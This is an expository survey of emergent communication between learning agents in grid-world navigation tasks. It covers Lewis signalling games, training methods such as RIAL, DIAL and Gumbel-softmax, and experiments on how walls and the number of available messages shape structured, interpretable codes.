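# Emergent communication between learning agents in grid-world navigation: what makes the messages structured and interpretable

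## The task: one agent knows the goal, another has to walk there

Emergent communication is the study of how learning agents come to share signals whose meanings nobody defined for them. An agent here is a computer program that observes something, acts, and adjusts its behaviour based on the results. Researchers give two or more agents a task that needs cooperation and a channel for symbols or numbers, reward them for success, and then examine what the messages have come to mean. Many of these tasks take place in a grid world, a small map of square cells with walls and a goal, where an agent moves one cell at a time. Navigation suits this research because a researcher can check a guess about a message by watching where the agent walks.

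*Learning to cooperate* (Kajić, Aygün and Precup, 2020) uses a version of the task that is about as simple as it can be. The room is five cells by five. The teacher (the paper's "sender") sees which cell holds the goal and sends a single symbol from a fixed list. The student (the "receiver") starts in the centre. It sees its own cell and the symbol, which stays in view, and it moves up, down, left or right until it reaches the goal or the episode ends. The episode has the same chance of being cut off at every step, and the cutoff comes after three, five or ten steps on average, depending on the setting, so a student that wanders often runs out of time. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if the student reaches the goal and 0 otherwise.

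This example illustrates most of the terms used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards. The state is everything that affects what happens next: the student's cell, the goal's cell, the walls and the symbol. The actions are the student's four moves and the teacher's choice of symbol. An agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. The task is partially observable because the teacher does not see the student and the student does not see the goal. If both agents saw the whole state, they would have nothing to communicate. Rewards vary between experiments. In a similar task in *Decoding Communications with Partial Information* (Cope and McBurney, 2025), the pair gains 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each earlier step.

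The Q-value is the total future reward that an agent expects from taking an action in a state and acting well afterwards, with later rewards usually counting for less. Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, each step of delay multiplies it by 0.9, and there are no random endings. If the goal is two cells above the centre of an empty room, a student at the centre can reach it in two moves by starting with "up", so the Q-value of "up" is 0.9. With any other first move, the student needs four moves, so the Q-value is 0.9³, or about 0.73. A student that knew the goal would therefore go up. Without a message, the goal could be in any of 24 cells, and the student's four Q-values at the centre are equal by symmetry. A useful message makes them differ, so that the student has a reason to prefer one direction.

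### Lewis's signalling game, and what walking adds to it

The division of labour between an informed party and one that can act comes from the philosopher David Lewis. His book *Convention* (1969) addressed an old puzzle. If words get their meaning by convention, and conventions are agreements, in what language did people make the first one? Lewis answered that a convention is a regularity that solves a coordination problem, and that it needs no agreement. In a coordination problem, several ways of acting would work equally well as long as everyone settles on the same one. According to the note *Convention for One* (2026), this is still arguably the received view in philosophy.

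In Lewis's own example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), a sexton knows whether the redcoats are staying at home, coming by land or coming by sea, and hangs zero, one or two lanterns in the belfry so that Paul Revere knows what to do. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, describes the basic game. Nature picks a state at random. The sender observes it and sends a signal, and the receiver observes only the signal and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right for each state, and both players get the same payoff. Suppose there are two states, two signals and two acts, and neither player ignores what they see. The sender then has two ways to assign signals to states, and the receiver has two ways to assign acts to signals. Two of the four pairings always succeed, and the other two always fail. Lewis called the successful pairings signalling systems. Skyrms points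 out that the signals in a failing pairing carry just as much information, since one could work out both the state and the resulting act from the signal, even though the act is wrong for that state.

Both grid-world papers present their task as Lewis's game with navigation added. Lewis's receiver acts only once, while the student acts many times, and each move changes the situation it faces next. In Lewis's game, players with only two signals for three equally likely states can succeed at most two-thirds of the time. In the grid world, if a symbol narrows the goal down to one quarter of the room, the student can still search that quarter cell by cell, though this makes the walk longer.

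When one agent has to walk to the goal, the other's messages can describe a whole route or only the next move, as well as a place. Cope and McBurney imagine two teachers, one that sends messages like "Go Up!" and one that sends messages like "Go to tile 9!". On a five-by-five grid, the first needs four messages and the second needs 25. Naming the tile also gives the student more freedom when two equally short paths lead to the goal, because the student can take either one, while "up" allows only the path that starts upwards. Not every teacher can use every kind of message. A teacher that sends a single symbol at the start cannot direct each step, and one that never sees the student cannot correct it after a wrong turn.

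### Why reward does not settle the meaning

Lewis remarked that words might be used to mean almost anything, and for these agents the remark can be turned into a short proof. Let *f*(*g*) be the symbol that the teacher sends for goal *g*, and let π(*a* | *p*, *m*) be the probability that the student takes action *a* in cell *p* with symbol *m* in view. Now take any one-to-one relabelling φ of the symbols. The new teacher sends φ(*f*(*g*)) where the old one sent *f*(*g*). The new student undoes the relabelling before it acts:

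π′(*a* | *p*, *m*) = π(*a* | *p*, φ⁻¹(*m*)).

Put the new teacher's symbol into the new student's policy, and the relabelling cancels:

π′(*a* | *p*, φ(*f*(*g*))) = π(*a* | *p*, *f*(*g*)).

If both agents relabel the symbols in the same way, each possible walk remains exactly as likely for every goal, so the expected reward is the same. This assumes that symbols affect the world only through the student's reading of them. Cope and McBurney build this assumption into their formal model, in which only moves determine what happens next in the environment. According to Skyrms, the same symmetry makes the meaning of signals in Lewis's game purely conventional. Even a small room allows many equally good codes. With 24 possible goals and 24 symbols, there are 24! (roughly 6 × 10²³) ways to give each goal its own symbol, and all of them earn the same expected reward.

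Which of these codes a pair of agents learns is then largely an accident of its training. People may settle on a solution because it stands out, as noon at Grand Central Station does for strangers who have to meet in New York, but no bare symbol stands out in this way. The agents may also fail to learn a good code. In *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, Barrett (2006) simulated learning by simple reinforcement and found that players with two states always approach a signalling system, but players with more than two can get stuck in a poorer code.

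In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) trained two agents on a five-by-five grid to both send and receive messages. Each agent sees the score of only one of two items, and they must pick up the more valuable item at the same moment. The trained pair succeeded in 98.7% of episodes, but pairing each agent with a copy of itself reduced success to 6.5%. Each had learned to understand its partner's messages but not its own. Habits of movement could in principle explain some of the failure, but the two agents also used different messages. In the same situations, they chose the same symbol only about a fifth of the time, no more often than if they had chosen at random from their four symbols.

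The relabelling argument also shows that, when messages are made of parts, reward does not favour orderly codes over disorderly ones. Suppose that the teacher sends two symbols, one for the goal's column and one for its row. If the 25 possible pairs are reassigned to the 25 cells at random and the student learns the new list, the reward is unchanged, even though no symbol stands for a column or row any longer. Any pressure towards an orderly code therefore has to come from the training or the channel. For example, an orderly code might be easier for a neural network to learn, or the designer might penalise the teacher for long messages.

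### Structured codes and interpretable codes

Papers in this field often describe a code as both "structured" and "interpretable", though neither property implies the other. A code is structured if its messages vary in a regular way with task variables, such as the position of the goal, the position of a wall or the best first move. It is interpretable if an observer can say what a message conveys and predict what the student will do with it.

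The first example is a structured code for a room whose columns and rows are numbered from 0 to 4. The teacher sends two digits. The first is the remainder when the column plus the row is divided by 5, and the second is the remainder when the column plus twice the row is divided by 5. A goal in column 1 and row 3 gets the message 4, 2. The code is regular, since every cell has its own message and the same formula produces them all. Yet an observer won't find a symbol that means "column 1", because either digit alone is compatible with every column and every row.

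In the opposite case, the code is a plain list of names, with a randomly chosen symbol for each of the 24 goals. An observer who has watched enough episodes can write a 24-entry dictionary and use it to predict where the student will stop, though not always by which path, since several may be equally short. The code is readable but has no pattern, so an observer who knows twenty entries still can't tell which of the remaining symbols belongs to which of the remaining cells. This matters when a goal turns up that the agents never met in training, because the list has no entry for it, while a regular code at least offers a way to compose one.

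### From simulated evolution to deep reinforcement learning

Scientists were simulating how signals emerge long before the present methods existed. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues trace this research back to Bayesian models of language learning and to evolutionary computation, in which programs that communicate well leave more descendants. Angelo Cangelosi and Domenico Parisi, for example, evolved a simple "language" in a population of neural networks in 1998. Philosophers building on Lewis also asked how signals could acquire meaning through evolution or simple learning. The standard game in this work treats each signal in isolation, whereas people build sentences out of parts, so *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) proposes receivers that learn from the parts of a message.

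From 2016 on, deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn by trial and error, changed the scale of the work. Jakob Foerster, Sainbayar Sukhbaatar, Angeliki Lazaridou and others trained networks to perceive, communicate and act together, with no human language to copy. Several papers reported that the agents developed codes that people could read and that were often compositional, meaning that each part of a message carried its own piece of the meaning.

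Kottur, Moura and colleagues (2017), in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog*, doubted that structured, interpretable messages emerge by themselves. In their game, which has no grid, one agent sees an object with a colour, a style and a shape. Each attribute has four possible values, which makes 64 objects. The other agent has to report two of the three attributes, and only it knows which two. The agents exchange single symbols over two rounds of question and answer. The researchers trained the pair on 80% of the objects and tested it on the rest, under three sets of restrictions. The agents scored 100% on the training objects in all three, so training reward did not distinguish between them.

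When each agent had 64 symbols, the informed agent mostly ignored the questions and gave every object its own pair of symbols, a list of names in the sense above. On new objects, the agents got both attributes right in 25.6% of cases. Kottur and colleagues then allowed three question symbols and twelve answer symbols, one for each attribute and one for each value, as a human designer would probably have done. The agents did not use them that way. The second answer could be understood only together with the first, and accuracy on new objects reached only 38.5%. Finally, the researchers cut the answers to four symbols and erased the informed agent's memory between rounds. Each question symbol then stood for one attribute, each answer symbol stood for a fixed value of the attribute asked about, and accuracy on new objects rose to 74.4%.

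These percentages come from a small test. A fifth of 64 objects is about 13, which with six possible tasks makes 78 cases, and the three percentages match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers. The last setting also changed both the vocabulary and the memory, so the experiment does not show which mattered more. But these details do not affect the negative result that agents can solve their task perfectly with a code that is neither compositional nor readable. More symbols may make it easier for them to do so.

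Three years later, Kajić and colleagues nevertheless described their navigating agents' code as interpretable, with signals for "left", "up" or "upper left room". Others have made similar claims about grid worlds. If reward did not select those meanings, something else in the experiments did, perhaps the number of symbols, the walls, what the teacher sees, or how the student learns. This raises the questions of which of these factors make a code structured, which make it interpretable, and how good the evidence is that the reported codes are either.

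## How the two agents come to share a message code

Carefully chosen messages help only if the student uses them, and the student gains nothing from using messages that the teacher picks at random. Researchers commonly train the pair to overcome this problem in one of three ways. The agents can learn from reward alone, the student's errors can be passed back through the channel to correct the teacher, or a separate network can compress what a trained teacher has learned. Each method gives the networks something different to learn from, which affects the codes that emerge.

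### A convention that grows from a coincidence

In a simple example, a goal is at the left or right end of a corridor with equal probability. The teacher sees where the goal is and sends A or B. The student starts in the middle, sees only the message, and walks left or right. Both receive a reward of 1 if the student finds the goal and 0 otherwise. If the student ignores the message and picks an end at random, the teacher's average reward is 0.5 whichever message it sends, wherever the goal is. If the teacher also picks its messages at random, the student's average reward is 0.5 whichever way it walks. Neither agent can then gain by changing its behaviour alone.

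A very simple learning rule can still solve this problem. *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* describes it with urns. The teacher has an urn for each goal, which starts with one ball for each message. The student has an urn for each message, which starts with one ball for each direction. The teacher draws a ball from the urn for the current goal and sends that message. The student then draws from the urn for that message and moves in the direction drawn. After a success, both put their ball back and add another of the same kind.

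Suppose that in the first round the goal is on the left, the teacher draws A and the student happens to go left. The teacher's urn for the left goal now contains two As and one B, and the student's urn for A contains two "lefts" and one "right". The teacher's expected rewards have changed:

| | Sending A | Sending B |
|---|---|---|
| Goal on the left | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Goal on the right | 1/3 | 1/2 |

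B is now the better message for the right-hand goal, although no success has yet involved B. After A, the goal is on the left with probability 4/7, and after B it is on the right with probability 3/5. The overall chance of success has risen only from 0.5 to about 0.514, but the next success is about twice as likely to fit the pattern of A for left and B for right as to break it. If the teacher had happened to draw B in the first round, the opposite convention would have been favored.

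Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) prove in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* that under this rule the expected reward rises on average for any number of states and signals. They cite an earlier proof that with two states and two signals, the players always end up with one signal for each state.

### Learning from reward alone

In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) applied the same idea to neural networks and called it reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL. In RIAL, a message is another kind of action. The teacher's network estimates the Q-value of each message, compares its estimate for the message it sent with the reward that followed, and changes its weights to reduce the error. The student does the same with its moves. Each agent treats the other as part of the environment, so the teacher learns about the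 student only through the reward.

Each agent's environment keeps changing because its partner is learning too. Deep Q-learning normally reuses old episodes as training data, but Foerster and colleagues switched this off because the partner in those episodes no longer behaves the same way. Other researchers replace Q-values with REINFORCE, a rule that makes a message more likely when the reward was better than expected and less likely when it was worse.

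RIAL worked on small problems and failed on slightly larger ones. Three agents learned an optimal strategy for a riddle about prisoners who can communicate only by leaving a light on or off. Four agents trained with RIAL did no better than agents without a communication channel when each had its own network. RIAL learned nothing useful in another game, where two agents had to tell each other the value of a handwritten digit, one bit at a time.

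Foerster and colleagues explain the difficulty with a calculation that also applies to the corridor. The goal is on the left, and the teacher sends A and expects a reward of 0.5. If the student goes left, the reward is 0.5 higher than expected, and if it goes right, 0.5 lower. While the student ignores the message, these errors cancel on average whether the teacher sends A or B, so the teacher has only chance fluctuations to learn from.

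Reward alone also gives the code little structure. The symbols are separate actions with no order or distance between them, so what the teacher learns about symbol 3 implies nothing about symbol 4. Any regularity has to come from the networks' inputs. A network tends to respond similarly to similar inputs, so neighbouring goals may well end up sharing a symbol.

### Letting the student's errors correct the teacher

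Foerster and colleagues' alternative is differentiable inter-agent learning, or DIAL. During training, the teacher sends the student's network a real number instead of a symbol. When the student's estimate is wrong, the training program calculates how a small change in each weight would have altered the error. This is the gradient, and networks learn by moving their weights in the direction that reduces the error. Under DIAL, the calculation continues backwards from the student's network through the message into the teacher's network, so the teacher also learns from the student's errors.

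Suppose the message in the corridor is a number *m* that starts near 0, and the student's random starting weights make its estimates depend slightly on *m*, so that it expects 0.5 + 0.05*m* from going left and 0.5 − 0.05*m* from going right. When the goal is on the left, a student that goes left receives 1, so its estimate was too low and a larger *m* would have raised it. A student that goes right receives 0, so its estimate was too high and a larger *m* would have lowered it. In both cases the derivative of the squared error with respect to *m* is −0.05, so the teacher's network moves towards sending a larger number for this goal. When the goal is on the right, both outcomes move it towards a smaller number. The updates therefore add up under DIAL instead of cancelling as they do under RIAL. DIAL still needs the student's estimates to depend slightly on the message at the start, but random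 starting weights almost always provide that.

After training, DIAL turns each number into a bit, 1 if it is positive and 0 if not. To prepare for this, Foerster and colleagues add random noise to the message during training and squeeze the result into the range from 0 to 1. In the prisoners' riddle, messages clustered around the middle of the range without noise, but split into two groups at the ends when noise was added, because noise does the least damage there. In this case, the sharp boundaries between symbols came from the channel. DIAL also solved the digit game, using a binary code for the digits.

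*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) introduced CommNet, in which agents exchange continuous messages. Each agent receives the average of the other agents' internal vectors, and a single large network contains all the agents. The agents learn to choose actions from reward, and gradients pass through the messages during training. One test used a traffic junction on a 14 × 14 grid, where each car sees only the cells next to it. With the simplest type of network, cars crashed in 20.6% of episodes without communication, 15.8% with discrete symbols and 2.2% with CommNet. The agents learned to use the discrete symbols from reward alone, so CommNet's lower crash rate could come from continuous messages, gradients through the messages, or both.

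Real symbols are a problem for this approach. Choosing one is a jump from A to B, and a tiny change in the teacher's weights usually changes nothing, so there is no gradient to pass back. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, offer a way round this, and many researchers on emergent communication use it:

1. The teacher's network gives each symbol a probability, say 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B.
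2. The program adds random noise from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each probability and picks the symbol with the highest total. This noise has the convenient property that A wins in exactly 60% of draws. If the noise is 0.2 for A and 0.9 for B, the totals are −0.31 and −0.02, and B wins.
3. The program also computes a smooth version of the choice, in which every symbol gets a share, *y*ᵢ = exp((log πᵢ + *g*ᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ exp((log πⱼ + *g*ⱼ)/τ). Here π is the probability, *g* is the noise, and τ is a "temperature". With τ = 1, B's share is 0.57, and with τ = 0.1 it is 0.95.
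4. The student receives the plain symbol B. When its error travels back, the program corrects the teacher as if the student had received the shares.

The last step, the "straight-through" part, makes the correction approximate. A lower temperature brings the shares closer to the real choice but, as *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) notes, makes the gradients vary more from one draw to the next. *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) used the method to train agents that send sequences of symbols. In one game in *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication* (2019), agents trained with it reached 100% success, compared with 76% for REINFORCE. In another game the scores were 99.9% and 89.9%, but much of that gap came from noise in REINFORCE's learning signal, since a variant with a better estimate of the expected reward reached 98.7%.

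Gradients give continuous codes some structure. A small change in a message usually changes the student's behaviour only slightly, so goals that require similar walks can have similar messages. Gumbel-softmax symbols, like RIAL's, are discrete, and no two are closer together than any other two. But to use gradients, the training program needs access to both networks. Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues (2019), in *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that this in effect turns several agents into one. The objection matters more if the aim is to explain how separate individuals come to share a language than if it is to build a pair of agents that works.

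### Compressing what a trained teacher already knows

The third approach avoids the coordination problem by fixing the code before the student starts learning. The teacher first learns to solve mazes alone. An autoencoder then learns to summarise the teacher's knowledge, for example its Q-matrix, the table of Q-values for every cell and action of one maze. One network, the encoder, compresses the table into a short list of numbers, which is the message, and a second network, the decoder, tries to rebuild the table from it. Both are trained to reduce the difference between the original table and the rebuilt one. The student then learns to act on the messages. In the pure form of this method, the encoder gets no feedback on how well the student does.

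Encoders tend to give similar inputs similar outputs, so we can expect structured messages before any student exists. But the structure reflects whatever helps with reconstruction, which may not be what the student needs. Chauhan and Bera (2026) prove in *Emergence, Not Bandwidth* that under a limit on message size, the best message depends on how much better one of the receiver's actions is than another, not on everything the sender sees. In a small problem that they solved exactly, the best code scored 1.0, and the code that best reconstructed the state scored 0.906. Communication could raise the score by only 0.2, so the reconstruction code lost 47% of the possible gain, though that percentage depends on the numbers they chose for the problem. A compressed Q-matrix should do better than a compressed picture of the maze because it already contains the values of the actions, but it still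 uses space on cells that the student may never enter.

### Ignored channels and shared messages

The corridor makes learning look easier than it usually is, because without a message both directions are equally good. If the goal is instead on the left 60% of the time, a student without information should always go left. Suppose the teacher has begun to favour A for the left and B for the right, but follows this pattern only 55% of the time. After B, the goal is still on the left with probability 0.55, so the student does best to go left whatever the message. The student should go right after B only if the teacher follows the pattern more than 60% of the time, and until then the teacher gets no extra reward for following it. Eccles and colleagues describe this problem in general terms. They add that a bonus for unpredictable choices, a common aid to exploration, makes it worse by pushing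 the teacher back towards random messages.

Agents that start to communicate may settle on a partial code through pooling, in which several goals share a message even though other messages are available. Suppose there are three equally likely goals and three messages. The teacher sends A for goals 1 and 2, and either B or C for goal 3. The student goes to goal 3 after B or C and guesses between the other two after A, so the pair succeeds two-thirds of the time. The pair would do better if B meant goal 2, but if only the teacher switched, the student would go to goal 3 when it should go to goal 2, and if only the student switched, it would miss goal 3 whenever the teacher sent B. Hu and colleagues prove that the urn rule has a positive chance of settling on any code of this kind, so the failures Barrett saw in simulations can persist however long the agents train.

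*Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (Bhardwaj, 2025) reports a case of pooling, where several locations share one message, in a three-by-three grid world. The teacher sees where a survivor is and sends one string of three letters from a three-letter alphabet, and the student has four turns to reach the survivor. Despite the method's name, Differentiable Inter-Agent Transformers, no gradient passes from student to teacher. The agents had 27 possible strings for nine cells but learned only two useful messages, AAA for one part of the grid and CCC for another, and the student searched the part indicated. Even with only two messages, the student saved 65% of survivors, compared with 34% for the baseline. When Bhardwaj added an obstacle at a random position, the agents found no stable code, and the student saved 39%, compared with 32% for the baseline.

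Bhardwaj's explanation resembles the urn story. A string acquires a meaning only if it happens to coincide with success slightly more often in one place than elsewhere, and random obstacles obscure such coincidences. A shortage of strings cannot explain the result without obstacles, because there were enough to give each cell three. The two messages are easy to read partly because they convey so little.

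Exploration can also cause pooling. In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) study a teacher that sees a position on a line and learns by Q-learning, while the student always gives the best reply to the teacher's current policy. Even when the messages start out uninformative, the pair ends up with at least 98% of the possible gain from communication in their standard setting, but it may never get the rest. Because the teacher sometimes sends a random message to explore, the student stays closer to the middle of the line than the message suggests. The teacher learns to compensate by exaggerating, and positions near the ends come to share a message.

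Agreement between agents is poor evidence that their code is good. In *Emergent Communication between Heterogeneous Visual Agents through Decentralized Learning* (2026), agents that accepted every message from their partner came to describe things in similar ways, but they used far fewer distinct messages and were bad at picking out the right item from a description.

### Rewarding informative messages and responsive students

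Eccles and colleagues tackle the ignored channel by giving each agent a reason to begin without waiting for the other. The teacher gets a bonus for "positive signalling", that is, for sending different messages in different situations. The bonus builds on the mutual information between the message *m* and what the teacher has experienced, *x*:

*I*(*m*; *x*) = *H*(*m*) − *H*(*m* | *x*).

*H* is entropy, a measure of unpredictability. In the original corridor, a teacher that always sends A for left and B for right scores one bit, because its messages are unpredictable overall but certain once the goal is known. A teacher that always sends A scores zero, as does one that picks at random. Maximising this score directly led to poor solutions, so the researchers had the teacher keep some randomness in each situation, typically about half the maximum.

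The student gets a bonus for "positive listening". The program runs the student's network a second time with the messages blanked out and rewards the student for the difference between the two sets of action probabilities. Neither bonus depends on whether the message is useful or the response sensible. The researchers point out that most ways of reacting to messages are harmful, but a student that reacts at all gives the teacher something to learn from.

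The bonuses were tested in a grid world called Treasure Hunt, which has four tunnels with a treasure at the bottom of one. The teacher can find the treasure but cannot reach it, and the student can reach it but has to search. At each step, an agent sees only the 5 × 5 square around it and sends one of five symbols. A run counted as good if it earned more than the best of 50 runs without communication. With reward alone, 28% of runs were good. The share rose to 64% with the listening bonus, 84% with the signalling bonus and 94% with both.

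To check that the student used the messages, the researchers replaced them with a constant stream of the symbol most closely tied to one tunnel. In a typical run, the student then reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 with the original messages. The teacher watched only the rightmost tunnel and reported whether it held the treasure, so the student had to search the other three when it did not. The bonuses had made the agents use the channel, but only crudely. The signalling bonus rewards any distinction, so it does not favour one that corresponds to places or routes.

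### Slow teachers, quick students

Recent work on training stability suggests that the two agents should change at different rates. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) analyses an informed and an uninformed agent that learn separately over many rounds. It bounds the pair's losses by the sum of two terms. The first depends on the quality of the informed agent's plan, and the second covers the losses while the other agent catches up after each change of plan. The informed agent should therefore change its policy rarely, and the uninformed one should adapt quickly. The total reward then approaches at least 63% of what the best fixed pair of policies would earn. Under a standard assumption about hard computational problems, no efficient method can guarantee a larger share.

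Some practical systems similarly limit how quickly the agents change. *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication* (Vital, Sardinha and Melo, 2025) trains both agents by reward alone in a game of picking out images, and penalises the teacher for moving far from a slowly updated average of its past policies. *SCALE-COMM* (2026) uses a slowly updated copy of the message encoder for the same purpose. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026) instead trains messages to help predict what the agents will observe next. This gives the messages content early on, but, as with an autoencoder, that content may not be what the task requires.

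Chauhan and Bera come closest to showing where learning fails. In one of their simulated tasks, two robot arms move a bar to a target that only one of them can see. The arm that sees the target can send one of four symbols at each decision. The arms succeeded in 94% of cases with a handwritten code, but in only 56% with a code learned through gradients, which was not reliably better than the 49% without messages. RIAL did somewhat better, at 69%, so learning through gradients does not guarantee that the arms will find a code. When the learned version started from networks trained with the handwritten code, so that the receiving arm already acted on the messages, success rose to 86%. These networks also brought movement skills and twice the training, so acting on the messages from the start does not explain the whole gain. Still, the result shows that four symbols were enough and that a learned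 code can last, which suggests that the main difficulty was finding one.

The agents did find a shared code in another of the researchers' tasks, which is closer to a grid world. An aircraft (the teacher) sees which of four sectors contains the goal and sends a message to a ground vehicle (the student), which has to drive there. Gradient training reached 98% success and RIAL nearly 100%, although for about the first two million of 15 million training steps the teacher sent practically the same message every time. When the researchers paired teachers and students from different runs, success fell to 14%. Even the best translation between their symbols left at least 77% of the gap, so the codes differed in more than their choice of symbols. Within a single run, the message predicted the goal's sector about as well as the direction in which the vehicle had to steer, so it was neither purely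 a place name nor purely an instruction.

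## One message per journey: naming places and routes

Kajić and colleagues studied a simpler case than the aircraft task. Their teacher sends only one symbol, at the start of the journey. They varied the number of possible messages and the position of the walls, and both affected what the messages stood for.

The experiments used five layouts, each five cells by five, called Pong, Four room, Two room, Flower and Empty room. Between one and five teachers saw the goal, and each sent a symbol without seeing the others' symbols. The channel capacity, the number of different messages the student can receive, is *N*ᴹ for *M* teachers with *N* symbols each. A capacity of 16, for example, can come from one teacher with 16 symbols, two with four each, or four with two each. Capacities ranged from 3 to 64. Each team trained for 20 million steps, and the analysis covers about 180,000 runs with the best-performing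 learning and exploration rates. The results therefore describe well-tuned agents and do not show how often an arbitrary team would find a good code.

All the agents learn from reward alone. A teacher's network receives a list of 25 numbers, with a 1 for the goal's cell and 0 for every other cell, and estimates the reward for sending each symbol. The lists for any two cells differ by the same amount, so they don't show which cells are neighbours. The student's network receives a similar list for its own cell and another for each teacher's symbol, and estimates the Q-values of the four moves. The student has no memory, so its move depends only on its position and the message. Apart from occasional random moves, each message therefore determines a single walk from the centre. If that walk returns to a cell, the student repeats the same loop until the episode ends.

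### Why the empty room needs eight messages

In the empty room, 4 of the 24 goals are one step from the centre, 8 are two steps away, 8 are three steps away, and the 4 corners are four steps away. A shortest path moves one step further from the centre each time, so it passes through exactly one cell at each distance. A message that fixes one walk can lead to only one of the eight goals at distance two by a shortest path, so the agents need at least eight messages to reach every goal this way.

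Eight are also enough. Two walks to the upper right corner, "right, right, up, up" and "up, right, up, right", together pass through seven different cells, including two at distance two and two at distance three. Rotating this pair by a quarter turn three times gives six more walks, and the eight together cover all 24 goals.

With fewer messages, the student has to search. Each message's walk can reach at most one new goal per step, which limits how good a code can be:

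| Messages | Goals per message | Average steps to the goal, at best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 12 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.5 |

More than eight messages cannot shorten the walks further, because with eight they already average 2.5 steps, the average distance to a goal. The experiments fit this count. In the empty room and the two-room layout, performance rose up to about eight or nine messages and then levelled off. We can learn less from the performance curve alone than from the count, because the researchers tested capacities of 3, 4, 5, 8, 9 and 16 but nothing between 5 and 8, and each point on the curve averages over teams with different numbers of teachers.

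The best possible gain shrinks with each added message, although Kajić and colleagues describe the rise as linear. If every step after the first has a one-in-five chance of ending the episode, agents can earn at most 71% of the theoretical maximum with three messages and 84% with four. The next four messages raise that limit by only 16 percentage points.

With enough messages, the teams did about as well as a single Q-learning agent that could see the goal. In every layout except the empty room, a pair with one teacher often learned faster than the single agent. The researchers suspect they had not tuned the single agent's network well enough. Another possible reason is that a student with eight messages has only eight walks to learn, while the single agent has to learn a separate policy for each goal.

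### Regions, routes and single cells

To see what the messages stood for, the researchers placed the goal in each cell in turn and coloured that cell by the symbol the trained teacher sent. They also gave the student each symbol and recorded the student's preferred move in every cell.

With three or four messages, the colours form connected regions. Four messages correspond to the rooms in the four-room layout and divide the empty room into four equal, symmetrical areas. For each message, the student visits every cell of the region once before looping back. Visiting six cells in six steps gives an average of 3.5 steps to reach a cell, the best possible with four messages.

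The teacher's input doesn't show which cells are neighbours, so the regions probably come from how the student walks. If the student already tends to go up and left after symbol 2, a teacher that sends symbol 2 for any goal along that walk gets a reward, and the student has more reason to keep walking there. Goals come to share a symbol when one walk can reach them all, and such goals are usually close together.

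With nine messages, most symbols cover goals that lie along a single shortest path, and a few name just one cell. As the number of available messages grows further, teachers increasingly give each goal its own symbol, and the code approaches the plain list of names described earlier. The task also stops rewarding compression at this point, because a student that knows the right route gains nothing from knowing where along it the goal lies.

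Kajić and colleagues compare the route messages to directions such as "Go 1 step up, 1 right, 1 up". Because the student always starts in the centre, the maps do not show whether a message names the route or the set of places along it. Starting the student elsewhere would help to tell which. It would walk towards the same cells if it treats the symbol as a place name, but might repeat the same moves and end up somewhere else if it treats the symbol as a route. The recorded moves cover the whole room, but they provide little evidence about cells away from the usual walk, which the student reached only through random moves and where it had little practice.

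### What walls change

Walls can reduce the number of messages needed. The agents need at least as many messages as the largest number of goals that are the same distance from the start. According to Kajić and colleagues, four shortest paths cover every goal in the Pong layout, while the other layouts need eight. Performance in Pong peaked at about four messages.

Pong also shows why a map of the teacher's symbols is not enough to interpret a code. In one run with three messages, the teacher used a single symbol for all the goals to the left of the centre, so an observer would translate it as "left". But once the student had entered the left corridor, it always turned the same way, and it visited the other part of the corridor only when it made a random move. If it always turned up, the symbol would mean "left" to the teacher and "left, then up" to the student. This is unavoidable because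 the student has no memory, so it cannot explore one end, come back and try the other.

The researchers also counted the shortest paths to all the goals in each layout: 14 in Pong, 22 in Four room, 32 in Two room, 44 in Flower and 64 in Empty room, where each corner alone has six. With three or four messages, teams came closer to the theoretical maximum in layouts with fewer shortest paths (correlation 0.42). The researchers attribute this to walls, which leave the student fewer ways to go. However, the correlation rests on only five layouts, and those with fewer shortest paths also tend to have less open space. Less open space may mean fewer goals for each message to cover, which could produce the same result. The correlation weakened as the number of messages grew and reversed once there were more messages than the agents needed.

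### Too few messages and too many

The path count shows what the best code could achieve, but agents may not find it. Talebirad, Redman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Signals to Structure*, using a game without navigation in which language models were both sender and receiver. The receiver used the sender's message to pick the right object out of four, drawn from a set of eight, and the pair had 200 rounds to agree on a code. With eight messages, accuracy in the last 50 rounds averaged only 54%, compared with 25% for guessing. Some of the eight runs went well, and the others got stuck. With 25 messages, agents that could keep a private notebook reached 87%. Talebirad and colleagues explain that if two objects end up with the same message, agents can easily move one of them to a spare message, but with only eight messages there are no spares because a perfect code uses them all.

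When two goals share a message by accident, the mistake does less harm because the student can often walk to both. This may be why performance in the empty room levelled off close to the theoretical minimum.

Having more messages than needed can also lower performance, as happened in Pong when there were more than five. Kajić and colleagues do not explain this, but a student that has to learn the same four routes under many symbols gets less practice with each. Talebirad and colleagues saw a similar decline in agents without a notebook, from 75% accuracy with 25 messages to 58% with 64, though with three runs at each capacity the difference could be due to chance.

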